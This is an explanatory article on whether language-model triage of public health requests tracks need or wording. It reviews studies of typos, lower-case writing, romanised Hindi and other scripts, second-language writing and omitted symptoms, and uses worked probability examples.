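# How wording affects priority when language models triage requests from the public

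## Triage, need and the ways people ask for help

Triage means sorting requests by urgency, so that scarce help goes first to those who need it soonest. Nurses triage patients at the entrance to an emergency department, and housing officers do something similar when they rank applicants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also triage requests, using what people type.

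Suppose two people write to the same clinic one morning. The first writes: "Since about six this morning I have had a tight pressure in my chest, and it spreads into my left arm. I feel sick and sweaty, and resting has not helped." The second writes: "from 6 in morning chest is tight, pressing, go to left arm. i am sick feeling and sweat. i rest but not help." Both messages report the same symptoms and the same start time, and both say that rest has not helped. A clinician going by these facts would treat the two as equally urgent. Whether a language model would also do so, despite the difference in wording, is an empirical question.

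The first writer has more articulacy, meaning skill in putting a need into words that an institution recognises. This includes standard spelling and grammar, relevant detail, a fitting tone and a clear case. A triage judgment is need-tracking if it changes when the underlying need changes but not when only the wording does.

### From message to queue

In most triage systems, a person or a program gives each request a category or a score, which determines its place in the queue. The best-known American example is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. More than 90% of US emergency departments use it, according to Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* describes an assessment in two steps. The nurse first judges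 how stable the patient is and how likely to deteriorate. If the patient is stable, the nurse then predicts how many "resources" (types of test or treatment, such as laboratory work, imaging or intravenous fluids) they will use.

| ESI level | Who belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | Patients who need a life-saving intervention |
| 2 | Patients in a high-risk situation, confused, or in severe pain |
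| 3 | Patients not at high risk who will need two or more resources |
| 4 | Patients not at high risk who will need one resource |
| 5 (least urgent) | Patients not at high risk who will need none |

A higher number means a longer wait. Under-triage is rating a request as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. The two mistakes harm different people. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that over-triage misallocates scarce resources, while under-triage endangers patients who need care quickly.

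A nurse using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) assigns a level based partly on vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and partly on judgment. A program that reads a typed message usually has no vital signs to check the text against, so its assessment depends more on the wording.

### Live use and trials

Language models already triage some requests from the public, while other uses exist only in trials. The best-documented flow of written requests is in general practice in England. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients submitted about 2.7 million online consultations in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. AI does not triage all of these, and the figures don't show how many it does. There is still little evidence on AI triage in this setting. Of the 22 studies of AI-supported triage that the paper tabulates,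 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the three in primary care relied on invented cases or interviews.

People already use consumer chatbots for triage, in a loose sense. Anyone can type symptoms into one, and an answer such as "see a doctor this week" is a triage judgment even if nobody set the chatbot up for triage.

Published tests of language models in emergency departments mostly use past records. The largest is probably in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), for which Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues gave seven models from 2025 the details of 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. They compared the models' answers with the ESI levels that physicians had assigned at the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5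 scored 0.465, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402 and GPT-5 in its faster "Instant" mode scored 0.176. All seven models tended to over-triage.

These numbers cannot show how wording affects priority, because the researchers had first converted the hospital's notes into standardised English case descriptions. The patients' own words were gone before any model received the text. Studies that start from a nurse's note of the main complaint have a similar limitation.

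Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage and found that the AI tools were good at telling sicker patients from less sick ones, but they wanted prospective trials and checks on how the tools perform for different groups before hospitals adopt them routinely. Most of what researchers know about the effects of wording in patients' messages to their doctors and in requests for public services comes from experiments, including some in which models rank homeless people for housing.

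### Four senses of need

Saying that triage should follow need assumes that people agree on what need is. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, argued that administrators and researchers used the word in four ways:

- Normative need is what an expert or professional defines as need, by holding a person's situation against a desirable standard.
- Felt need is what people say they want when someone asks them.
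- Expressed need, or demand, is "felt need turned into action": the person applies, telephones or joins the waiting list.
- Comparative need comes from looking at who already receives a service. Someone with the same characteristics who does not receive it is in need.

The four kinds of need partly overlap, and each has a counterpart in triage. When researchers test a model, they usually judge its answers against the urgency that qualified people assigned to the case. This reference label corresponds to normative need. Bradshaw warned that normative need is "in no sense absolute", since experts hold different values and may set conflicting standards. Two good nurses can therefore disagree about a patient even if both have read the case correctly. Comparative need is the reasoning behind the two chest-pain messages. If six facts put the first writer at level 2, the same six facts should put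 the second writer there too.

A text-based system can work only from expressed need, so a better model does not help people who send no message. Much need is never expressed. Bradshaw's list of reasons included stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures and not knowing that a service exists, and he added that people are often reluctant to admit a loss of independence.

In his scheme, a person either demands a service or does not. But when two people with the same felt need both ask in writing, one may express it better than the other. How well people express their need therefore acts as a second filter, after whether they ask at all.

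### The wording effect and the omission effect

A third message to the clinic might read, "chest not good since morning. feel sick. please doctor call." The writer has the same condition as the other two, but doesn't mention the pressure, the arm symptoms, the sweating or that resting didn't help.

A wording effect is a change in assigned urgency when the same facts are expressed differently. An example would be a model rating the second message as less urgent than the first. An omission effect is a change in urgency because a less fluent request leaves out facts that matter, as would be the case if the model rated the third message lower because of what is missing.

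A wording effect and an omission effect feel the same to the person waiting, but they are different failures. The second message gave the model everything it needed, and the model still got the answer wrong. For the third, a lower rating might be a fair reading of a thin report. The mistake would be to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, or to decide at all before anyone had asked a question. Fixing a wording effect requires a model that reads unpolished language as well as polished language, whereas an omission effect calls for a follow-up question.

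A researcher who rewrites a message but keeps its facts the same measures only the effect of wording. People who write with difficulty are likely to differ from others in which facts they include as well as in how they word them. Where both differences lower their priority, such an experiment will understate their disadvantage.

### Need, style and message

A small formal model keeps these ideas apart. It comes, with slightly different letters, from Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, who used it to test language models on simulated patients who exaggerate or play down their symptoms. There are four quantities:

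- S is the person's actual situation, such as the clinical condition. It stands for the need.
- F is the style in which the person reports things.
- X is the message, which S and F produce together.
- Y is the correct urgency.

The central assumption is that once the situation S is known, the style F adds no information about the urgency Y, so P(Y | S, F) = P(Y | S). Lee and colleagues impose the same kind of rule for demographics, requiring a model to give the same answer for every combination of sex and race when the clinical information is held fixed. They concede that sex can sometimes bear on urgency, but adopt the rule because the current ESI guidelines do not sort patients by demographics.

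A triage system should not ignore style, because it has to infer a person's need from their message, and style affects what the words are evidence of. In an example from Samanta and colleagues, a patient who reports the "worst pain ever" may be accurately describing a critical condition or may be a hypochondriac with a minor ailment.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that one in ten people with a certain complaint has something serious. Plain reporters write "worst pain ever" in 60% of serious cases and 2% of minor ones, while exaggerating reporters write it in 90% of serious cases and 60% of minor ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the case is serious, given the phrase, is

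- for a plain reporter: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 77%;
- for an exaggerating reporter: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%.

If half the writers are of each kind and the system cannot tell them apart, the answer is about 21%. A system that disregarded style would therefore underestimate the urgency of the plain reporter's request and somewhat overestimate the other's. Style also matters when people understate their problems. Someone who never complains but reports being "a bit uncomfortable" may deserve a quick call back.

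There are two reasons for caution about using style in this way. First, a single message is weak evidence of how its writer usually talks, and wrongly guessing that someone exaggerates leads to under-triage. Second, even the 14% in the example might justify seeing the patient soon if the serious condition is dangerous enough.

*BayesBench* treats a person's situation and writing style as independent, but the two are often linked. People who are in pain or short of breath write shorter sentences. Confusion is one of the grounds for ESI level 2, and a scrambled message may come from someone writing in a third language or from someone having a stroke. If the writer is having a stroke, the scrambling is a symptom, and a system that removed it would lose evidence about the person's situation.

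A model that tracks need may therefore use style to interpret the facts in a message, but style should not otherwise affect the score. The missing articles in the second chest-pain message reflect the writer's English and, as far as anyone can tell, have no connection to the writer's heart, so they should not change the message's priority.

### What a few points cost

A small wording effect can change who gets seen when requests have similar scores. Suppose a clinic scores requests from 0 to 100, has room today for the top 50, and has two requests at every score point near the cut-off. One request merits 72 on its facts, which would rank it 47th, but clumsy wording lowers its score by 3 points. It drops about six places, to roughly 53rd depending on ties, and the clinic instead sees the person who would have been 51st.

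In general, the number of places a request loses is roughly the penalty multiplied by the number of requests per point. With 20 requests per point, the same 3-point penalty would move a request down about 60 places. If the request is far from the cut-off, the same penalty may make no difference that day. The average error across all requests is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows where requests cluster and where the cut-off falls.

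On a five-level triage scale, a slight effect of wording leaves most people at the same level but moves a few down a whole level, which puts them behind everyone at the level they should have had.

Emergency patients who are given too low a priority may wait longer for treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses and classed 36.7% of them as under-triaged. Among patients with bleeding around the brain who received blood-pressure medicine, the order came 33.3 minutes later for those who were under-triaged (118.3 minutes after arrival against 85.0). Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the order for a heart-rate drug came 17.6 minutes later for those who were under-triaged. These associations don't show that under-triage caused the delays,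 since patients whose illness looks unusual may be harder both to triage and to diagnose.

For one kind of heart attack, triage accuracy barely affected the timing of the key tests. Every hospital in the study had a protocol for nurses to obtain a rapid heart tracing, which was typically ordered in less than five minutes whatever the triage level. A wrong triage score does less harm when a fixed rule triggers the first test.

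### How well people do it

Human triage is the natural benchmark for a model, but it is often inaccurate. The main evidence comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. It compared each patient's ESI level with the care they went on to receive. By that measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, with over-triage in 28.9% and under-triage in 3.3%. The under-triage figure is low partly because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed one of the two most critical grades of intervention, only 65.9% had received level 1 or 2. The study judged triage decisions using information that nurses did not have at the time, and it covers a version of the scale that has since been replaced. Other scales are not clearly more accurate.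 *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* gives an accuracy range of 56% to 87% across the ESI and the Manchester, Australasian and Canadian systems.

In the Californian data, nurses under-triaged about 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients'. After adjustment for many factors, including age, vital signs and other illnesses, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

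Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, found a related pattern in 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Among patients with chest pain, the average ESI level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. If each affected patient moves by one level, the gap of 0.13 between White and Hispanic patients means that 13 in every 100 Hispanic patients with chest pain are rated one level less urgent than they would be if the averages matched. Joseph and colleagues point out that the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most, because departments give level 2 patients priority for beds.

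The findings on language disagree. In the same hospitals, patients whose main language was not English received slightly less urgent levels for chest pain (2.62 against 2.59), abdominal pain and nausea. Yet physicians then did more work on them, which suggests that their cases were not less serious. Joseph and colleagues suggest that interpreting uses up some of the few minutes available, so the nurse shortens the interview and misses details, which amounts to an omission effect in human triage. Hoffmann and colleagues studied children's visits for mental and behavioural health at 15 departments and also found more under-triage among families who preferred Spanish, with adjusted odds 1.31 times those of English speakers.

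In the Californian study, by contrast, patients whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk of under-triage (a relative risk of 0.95). If physicians order extra tests for patients they cannot easily question, a measure based on the care received should tend to exaggerate under-triage in this group, which makes the lower figure harder to dismiss. It seems that American triage disadvantages some patients with limited English in some places, but that nobody has shown it does so uniformly.

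The closest human parallel to the problem of wording comes from *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023). The study compared complaints triaged on the patient's own account, such as pain or breathlessness, with those triaged on a measurement, a third party's observation or a fixed protocol. In 297,355 visits to one urban hospital, Black patients' odds of going straight to the high-acuity area were 0.83 times those of White patients when they reported pain, and 0.79 times when they reported breathlessness. The study detected no such gap for fever, low blood pressure or an altered mental state, and every patient with a stroke alert went to a high-acuity setting. Some of these null results are imprecise. Only 638 patients had an altered mental state, too few to rule out a large gap in either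 direction. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if disparities arise when nurses have to weigh a patient's words.

The study cannot show what in those words, or in the listener, made the difference. The records hold a complaint such as "chest pain" and not the sentences in which the patient described it, so the effects of phrasing, of what patients left out and of how nurses regarded them cannot be separated. Hospital records also often supply the reference labels for testing models, and a model that agreed perfectly with them would reproduce the nurses' mistakes along with their skill. Models do have one advantage over nurses as experimental subjects, because a researcher can give a model the same case twice, in different words, without the first reading affecting the second. A nurse who had just assessed a patient would remember the case.

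## Typing errors, informal writing and script

A paired test gives a model two versions of one request that differ only in the feature under study. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known one on patients' messages in *The Medium is the Message*. They started with 61 questions by invented cancer patients, each with a short medical record, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out conditions that affect only one sex, then altered each text in nine ways.

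Simple rules produced five of the alterations: exclamation marks in place of full stops, all capitals, all lower case, typing errors (a wrong or extra letter at 3% of positions) and stray spaces or line breaks (at 1.5% of positions). Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed mentions of gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", or added what the researchers called "colorful" language (exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really"). The typing errors and stray spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience of computers.

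Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, wrote ordinary replies to every version: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama-3-8B then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

### How the study measured change

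Gourabathina and colleagues used three measures:

- The recommendation shift is the share of cases in which the altered message gets a different decision from the original. This is a flip rate, because it counts changes in either direction.
- Reduced care counts only the changes towards less care, such as from "visit a clinician" to "no visit needed".
- Reduced-care errors are reductions that contradict a clinician's own answer, which serves as the reference label. The researchers had such labels for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

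Models choose their words partly at random, so they sometimes change their decision even when the message stays the same. The researchers measured how often this happened by giving each model the original message several times, then subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. A figure of 7 therefore means that decisions changed 7 percentage points more often than when the original message was repeated. The table gives averages over the four models and both sets of cases, with brackets around values that are not statistically significant.

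| Alteration | Home care: any change | Home care: reduced care | Home care: errors | Visit: any change | Visit: reduced care | Visit: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
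| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | (1.0) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | (1.1) |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

For visits, the reductions often exceed the total change. This can happen because each figure has its own baseline subtracted. An alteration may produce more moves towards less care than repetition does, but fewer towards more care. Reductions in resources were small, at most 1.5 points, and the estimates for typing errors and uncertain language were slightly below zero.

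### What the headlines missed

*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, MIT News' account of the university's study, gives the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage for all nine alterations. But the figures of that size in the paper count changes in both directions. The increase in changes towards home care ranged from 1.0 to 6.5 points.

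The difference between a change in advice and a change towards less care matters most for typing errors. The home-care decision changed 7.0 percentage points more often with typing errors than with repetition, but moves towards less care rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6. If both figures are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions imply, about six of the seven points were moves towards more care. Typing errors therefore made the advice less stable without clearly reducing the care recommended. However, wrong advice to stay at home rose by 1.8 points and moves away from a visit by 1.9.

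Lower-case writing had a clearer effect than typing errors. It raised moves towards home care by 5.2 points and the corresponding errors by 4.6 points. This is probably the cleanest wording effect in the study, because removing capitals doesn't change any words or spellings. Many people also type in lower case on a phone.

Colourful language had the largest effects on home care. The models moved towards home care in 6.5 percentage points more cases, although a patient who writes "Oh god" might be expected to seem more urgent. Uncertain language also changed many decisions, but with a smaller shift towards less care. Both rewrites also change the facts slightly. Llama-3-8B was instructed to add words such as "very", which can change how bad a symptom sounds, and a patient who "thinks" a rash has appeared is less certain of it than one who reports a rash.

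The ranking of the alterations may also depend on the models' settings. In another run with randomness switched off, swapping the patient's gender changed the most home-care decisions (32.5%), and colourful language ranked fourth (25.5%). That run is hard to interpret because the baseline is 24.0% in the table but is treated as zero in the accompanying text.

Women fared worse than men under most of the alterations. The models changed their advice on whether to make a visit more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly advised women against going. Stray spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. Home-care recommendations changed more often for men, but more of the changes for women were towards managing at home, including when that was wrong. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed,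 although no model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases presented either as written descriptions or through conversations with a simulated patient. Each of the seven alterations lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and typing errors lowered it by 6.5 to 7.5 points. A model that gets the diagnosis wrong can still assign the right urgency, but these results make it harder to dismiss the first set as the result of a few unusual cases.

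The main triage results still rest on 208 texts and on a small model that rewrote some of the messages and extracted the decisions, although the researchers checked its work by hand. The typing errors are also artificial. In one example, "past few days" becomes "pastV feWw days", which is not how people usually misspell words. None of the nine alterations imitates the grammar of someone writing in a second language, so the experiment did not test anything like the second chest-pain message, which is missing articles and verbs.

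Gourabathina and colleagues present their results as evidence of brittleness and do not claim that a given alteration will reliably shift advice in one direction. That caution looks wise, since *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, found that altered messages pushed models towards recommending unnecessary care.

### Indian languages in Roman letters

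Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Roman letters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example of "aap kaise hain", Hindi for "how are you?". The vocabulary and grammar remain Hindi, but the spelling varies from writer to writer. Most tests of models in these languages use only the native script.

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, tested eight models on real WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers, supplied by an Indian maternal-health charity. In the full collection of about 133,000 conversations, 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages were in Roman letters. The researchers sampled 3,153 messages, of which 321 were in English. The rest were in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali, with 1,058 in native script and 1,774 in Roman letters.

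Trained annotators used guidelines written with medical experts to label each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". Two independent sets of labels for 200 messages agreed 87.5% of the time. The models chose among the same three labels, using a list of emergency symptoms.

The researchers scored the models by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines, for each label, the share of its messages that a model finds and how often the model is right when it uses that label. The best models scored in the high 70s or low 80s overall. Every model did worst on messages in Roman script. The leading models scored between 1 and 8 points lower on average in Roman script than in native script. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points. The losses were largest in Nepali, often more than 15 points and as many as 24.

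People who write in Roman letters might also send different kinds of request, so real messages alone cannot isolate the effect of script. Khullar and colleagues therefore took 453 English prompts from HealthBench, a medical test set in which physicians had judged whether each case was an emergency, and had GPT-4o translate them into all six languages in both scripts. With the content held constant, five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points, much as it had on the real messages. GPT-4o's romanisation is probably more regular than people's own, so this test may miss some of the difficulty of real spelling.

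The researchers estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors among the 41 million people the charity has reached. They assume that 56% of these people write in Roman letters and apply an average penalty of 8.6%. The estimate is an illustration of scale. It in effect counts one triaged message per person, and the study used past messages rather than a live system.

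### When the answer is "insufficient information"

An average score does not show which mistakes a model makes. The next table shows where Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3 placed the real messages, averaged over the four models.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
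| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in either script, and most of the script gap came from routine questions. The models were less likely to dismiss a romanised emergency as a non-emergency and more likely to label it "insufficient information". They used that label far too often in every script, since annotators had given it to only 2.4% of the messages.

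The label's effect on someone in a queue depends on what happens next. If it triggers an immediate question or a call from a nurse, the person loses a few minutes. If the system sends an automatic request for more detail and moves on, the label amounts to under-triage, because an emergency waits until the person replies and some people won't.

If a clinic treats every "insufficient information" message as urgent until someone has checked it, about 85 of every 100 romanised emergencies would get prompt attention, against 79 in native script. If the clinic instead leaves those messages with the routine ones, the figures are about 65 and 67. The clinic's rule could therefore determine which group of emergency patients gets prompt attention more often, even with the same model. Treating these messages as urgent would also add a quarter of the routine romanised questions to the urgent ones.

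The instructions may have encouraged the overuse because they listed "poorly written messages" among the examples of insufficient information, even though they also told the models not to penalise informal or ungrammatical messages. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the instructions for the HealthBench check did not include that phrase and romanised messages still did worse.

### Understood, then misclassified

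A model might mislabel a romanised message because it cannot read the text, or it might read the text correctly and still choose the wrong label. In one real example, a Hindi speaker asked in Roman letters what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described the message as "a general inquiry", which should have made it a non-emergency, but called it too vague to classify. The model did classify a similar question written in Marathi script.

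To see how common this was, Khullar and colleagues examined the written reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, produced before answering. They used GPT-5.1 to judge whether that reasoning captured the message, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. In the HealthBench check, Qwen3-32B's reasoning captured the message in 92% of its errors on romanised Hindi, but only 31% of those on Kannada and Telugu. The shares were lower on real messages: 73% for Hindi, 26% for Telugu and 19% for Kannada.

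The researchers then kept only the 1,527 HealthBench pairs in which the model had understood both versions. Native-script messages scored 74.8, within a tenth of a point of English, while romanised messages scored 70.9. Romanised messages still scored 11.2 points lower than native script in Kannada and 8.9 lower in Marathi, but only 2.0 lower in Hindi, and they scored slightly higher in Punjabi.

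One of these pairs concerns a patient with stomach pain and fever three days after colon surgery. Physicians had rated the case an emergency. Given the romanised Hindi version, the model identified the operation and both symptoms, mentioned possible infection and called the symptoms red flags. It then cited a lack of detail in the message and classified it in the middle category, "conditionally emergent".

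This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always show what determined its answer. GPT-5.1 was also allowed to overlook minor distortions, so some of the remaining penalty may come from details the model missed when reading. Even so, a developer who checks only whether a model can translate romanised Hindi would miss many of these errors.

### Converting the script and routing uncertain cases

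Changing the script improved triage, as expected if script causes the problem. When GPT-4o rewrote the real romanised messages in native script before triage, its own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Both models then scored about as well as they had on messages originally in native script. Translating the romanised messages into English also helped, but less, perhaps because translation loses more of the meaning.

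The researchers then built the conversion into the triage step, using a "script-aware" prompt to have the model rewrite the message in clean native script, reason step by step and then choose a label. They compared using this prompt for every message with using it only when the model had first answered "insufficient information". The table shows the results for romanised messages.

| Model | Method | Weighted F1 | Emergencies recognised |
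|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct triage | 75.9 | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | Script-aware prompt for all | 77.7 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | Script-aware prompt for uncertain cases | 82.5 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Direct triage | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-80B | Script-aware prompt for all | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Script-aware prompt for uncertain cases | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Applying the prompt to every message improved GPT-4o's overall score but made it miss about 13 more of every 100 emergencies. A team that tracked only the overall score would have counted this as progress. Because the prompt combined conversion with step-by-step reasoning, the experiment cannot show which caused the additional misses.

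Routing only the uncertain cases worked better for emergencies in both models, and needed the second step for only 24% of messages with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen3-80B. But this method never rechecks a message first labelled "non-emergency", so it cannot catch an emergency that the model confidently mislabels. It still missed around three in ten romanised emergencies. Khullar and colleagues designed the method after studying errors on the same messages, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

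### Newer models and second languages

Several tests from 2026 use newer models but address related questions. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) put 60 low-risk health questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3. The questions varied in language (English or Chinese), formality and apparent health literacy, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how much useful content they left out. Colloquial writing made almost no difference (0.003 points). Less technical and less structured wording made the answers slightly worse (0.12 points) in all five models. Overall, Chinese questions got slightly fuller answers than English ones. These results suggest that informality alone matters little to recent models, but the test deliberately excluded urgent questions.

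*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested an urgent decision by giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the same symptoms in six languages, 30 times in each. The symptoms were two weeks of headache with blurred vision and nausea.

The model rated severity almost identically across languages, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Yet it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish and none in Hindi or Japanese. Language would have made little difference in a queue ordered by severity score, but a queue based on the recommended action would have treated the writers differently.

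Wong argues that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits of care. Some results fit this explanation. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate of emergency-room recommendations to 7%, and translating the Japanese message into English raised it from zero to 37%, so the model had evidently understood the Japanese. But location does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the spread between languages widened when every message placed the patient in the United States. The rate was then 40% in English, 47% in Japanese, 73% in Hindi and 97% in Chinese. The test covers one model and one set of symptoms, and has no reference label to show which recommendation was right.

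Ratings from a much weaker model varied more. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 rated the same gas leak "critical" in English, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. The model officially supports only eight languages, and machine translation may have weakened some of the messages, so this result is weak evidence about current leading systems.

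The most detailed evidence on second-language English comes from writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of skill, and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. The researchers rated each request from 1 to 4 on features such as content, organisation and vocabulary. For features retained in their analysis, a one-point improvement raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models' answers largely did not repeat users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but requests with thin content, loose organisation or limited vocabulary led to answers with the same weaknesses. In a request for help, thin content could cause an omission effect.

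## Facts that a less fluent request leaves out

A model that copes well with poor spelling can still misjudge a request that leaves out important facts. Before a fact can affect someone's priority, the person has to notice the symptom, judge that it matters, find words for it and make it prominent enough for the reader to weigh. Modest differences at each step compound. To use invented numbers, if a person manages each step nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, about 66% of the important facts get through (0.9⁴). At seven times in ten, only 24% do (0.7⁴).

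Experience with doctors probably helps people know which facts to include. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), an interview study of people who consult chatbots about their health, one participant described symptoms first, then timing and severity, because their doctor usually focused on those. Six of the 15 participants worried about leaving something out.

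A model that ignored style completely would still favour people who write requests well, because they may include facts that a less fluent person in the same condition leaves out.

### One headache, told twice

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model assigns her to routine follow-up without a question about how the pain began.

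Suppose two women with this condition write to a clinic. One writes: "I've had a terrible headache since yesterday. It started as I lifted a suitcase and was at its worst within seconds." The other writes: "I have had a headache since yesterday." Both messages are in standard English, so spelling and grammar cannot explain a difference in priority.

Some more invented numbers show what the missing sentence is worth. Say that 1 in 100 people who write in about a headache has a bleed, and that the pain peaks within seconds in 90% of bleeds and 5% of other headaches. For the first writer, the chance of a bleed is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%. For the second, it depends on how reliably people mention a sudden onset:

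- If everyone who has this symptom mentions it, her silence means that she doesn't have it, and the chance is about 0.1%.
- If only 30% of those who have it mention it, the chance is about 0.7%, not far below the 1% for headaches in general.

A model that treats whatever a request omits as absent is right about people who report everything, but underestimates the risk for others by a factor of about seven.

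The clinic could get the missing fact by asking, "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?" If she answers "seconds", her chance rises to 15%, the same as the first writer's. If the pain built up over hours, her chance falls to 0.1%. "Can you tell me more?" would be a worse question, because she would still have to know that timing matters.

### What members of the public pass on

Researchers cannot detect an omission effect with some test sets. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators assigned urgency from each message's text alone. Under that rule, the second headache message would probably get a low reference label, and a model that gave the same label would count as correct. To measure the effect of omission, researchers need to know the person's situation independently of the message.

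*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people published in *Nature Medicine*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since replaced. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full case description, but the figure was below 34.5% when members of the public used them. Participants with a model did no better than a control group without one.

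Accounts of the study differ on the cause. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute more of it to the models. They say that a model often named the right condition during the conversation but failed to ask for the missing detail, or that the right answer did not reach the final decision. An answer lost on the way back to the user is a failure of communication rather than a result of missing information, so omissions explain only part of the 60-point fall. These figures also measure whether anyone named the condition, which is a different task from judging its urgency.

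The participants were relaying facts that the researchers had already set out for them in written cases. Real patients have to notice those facts themselves, often while ill.

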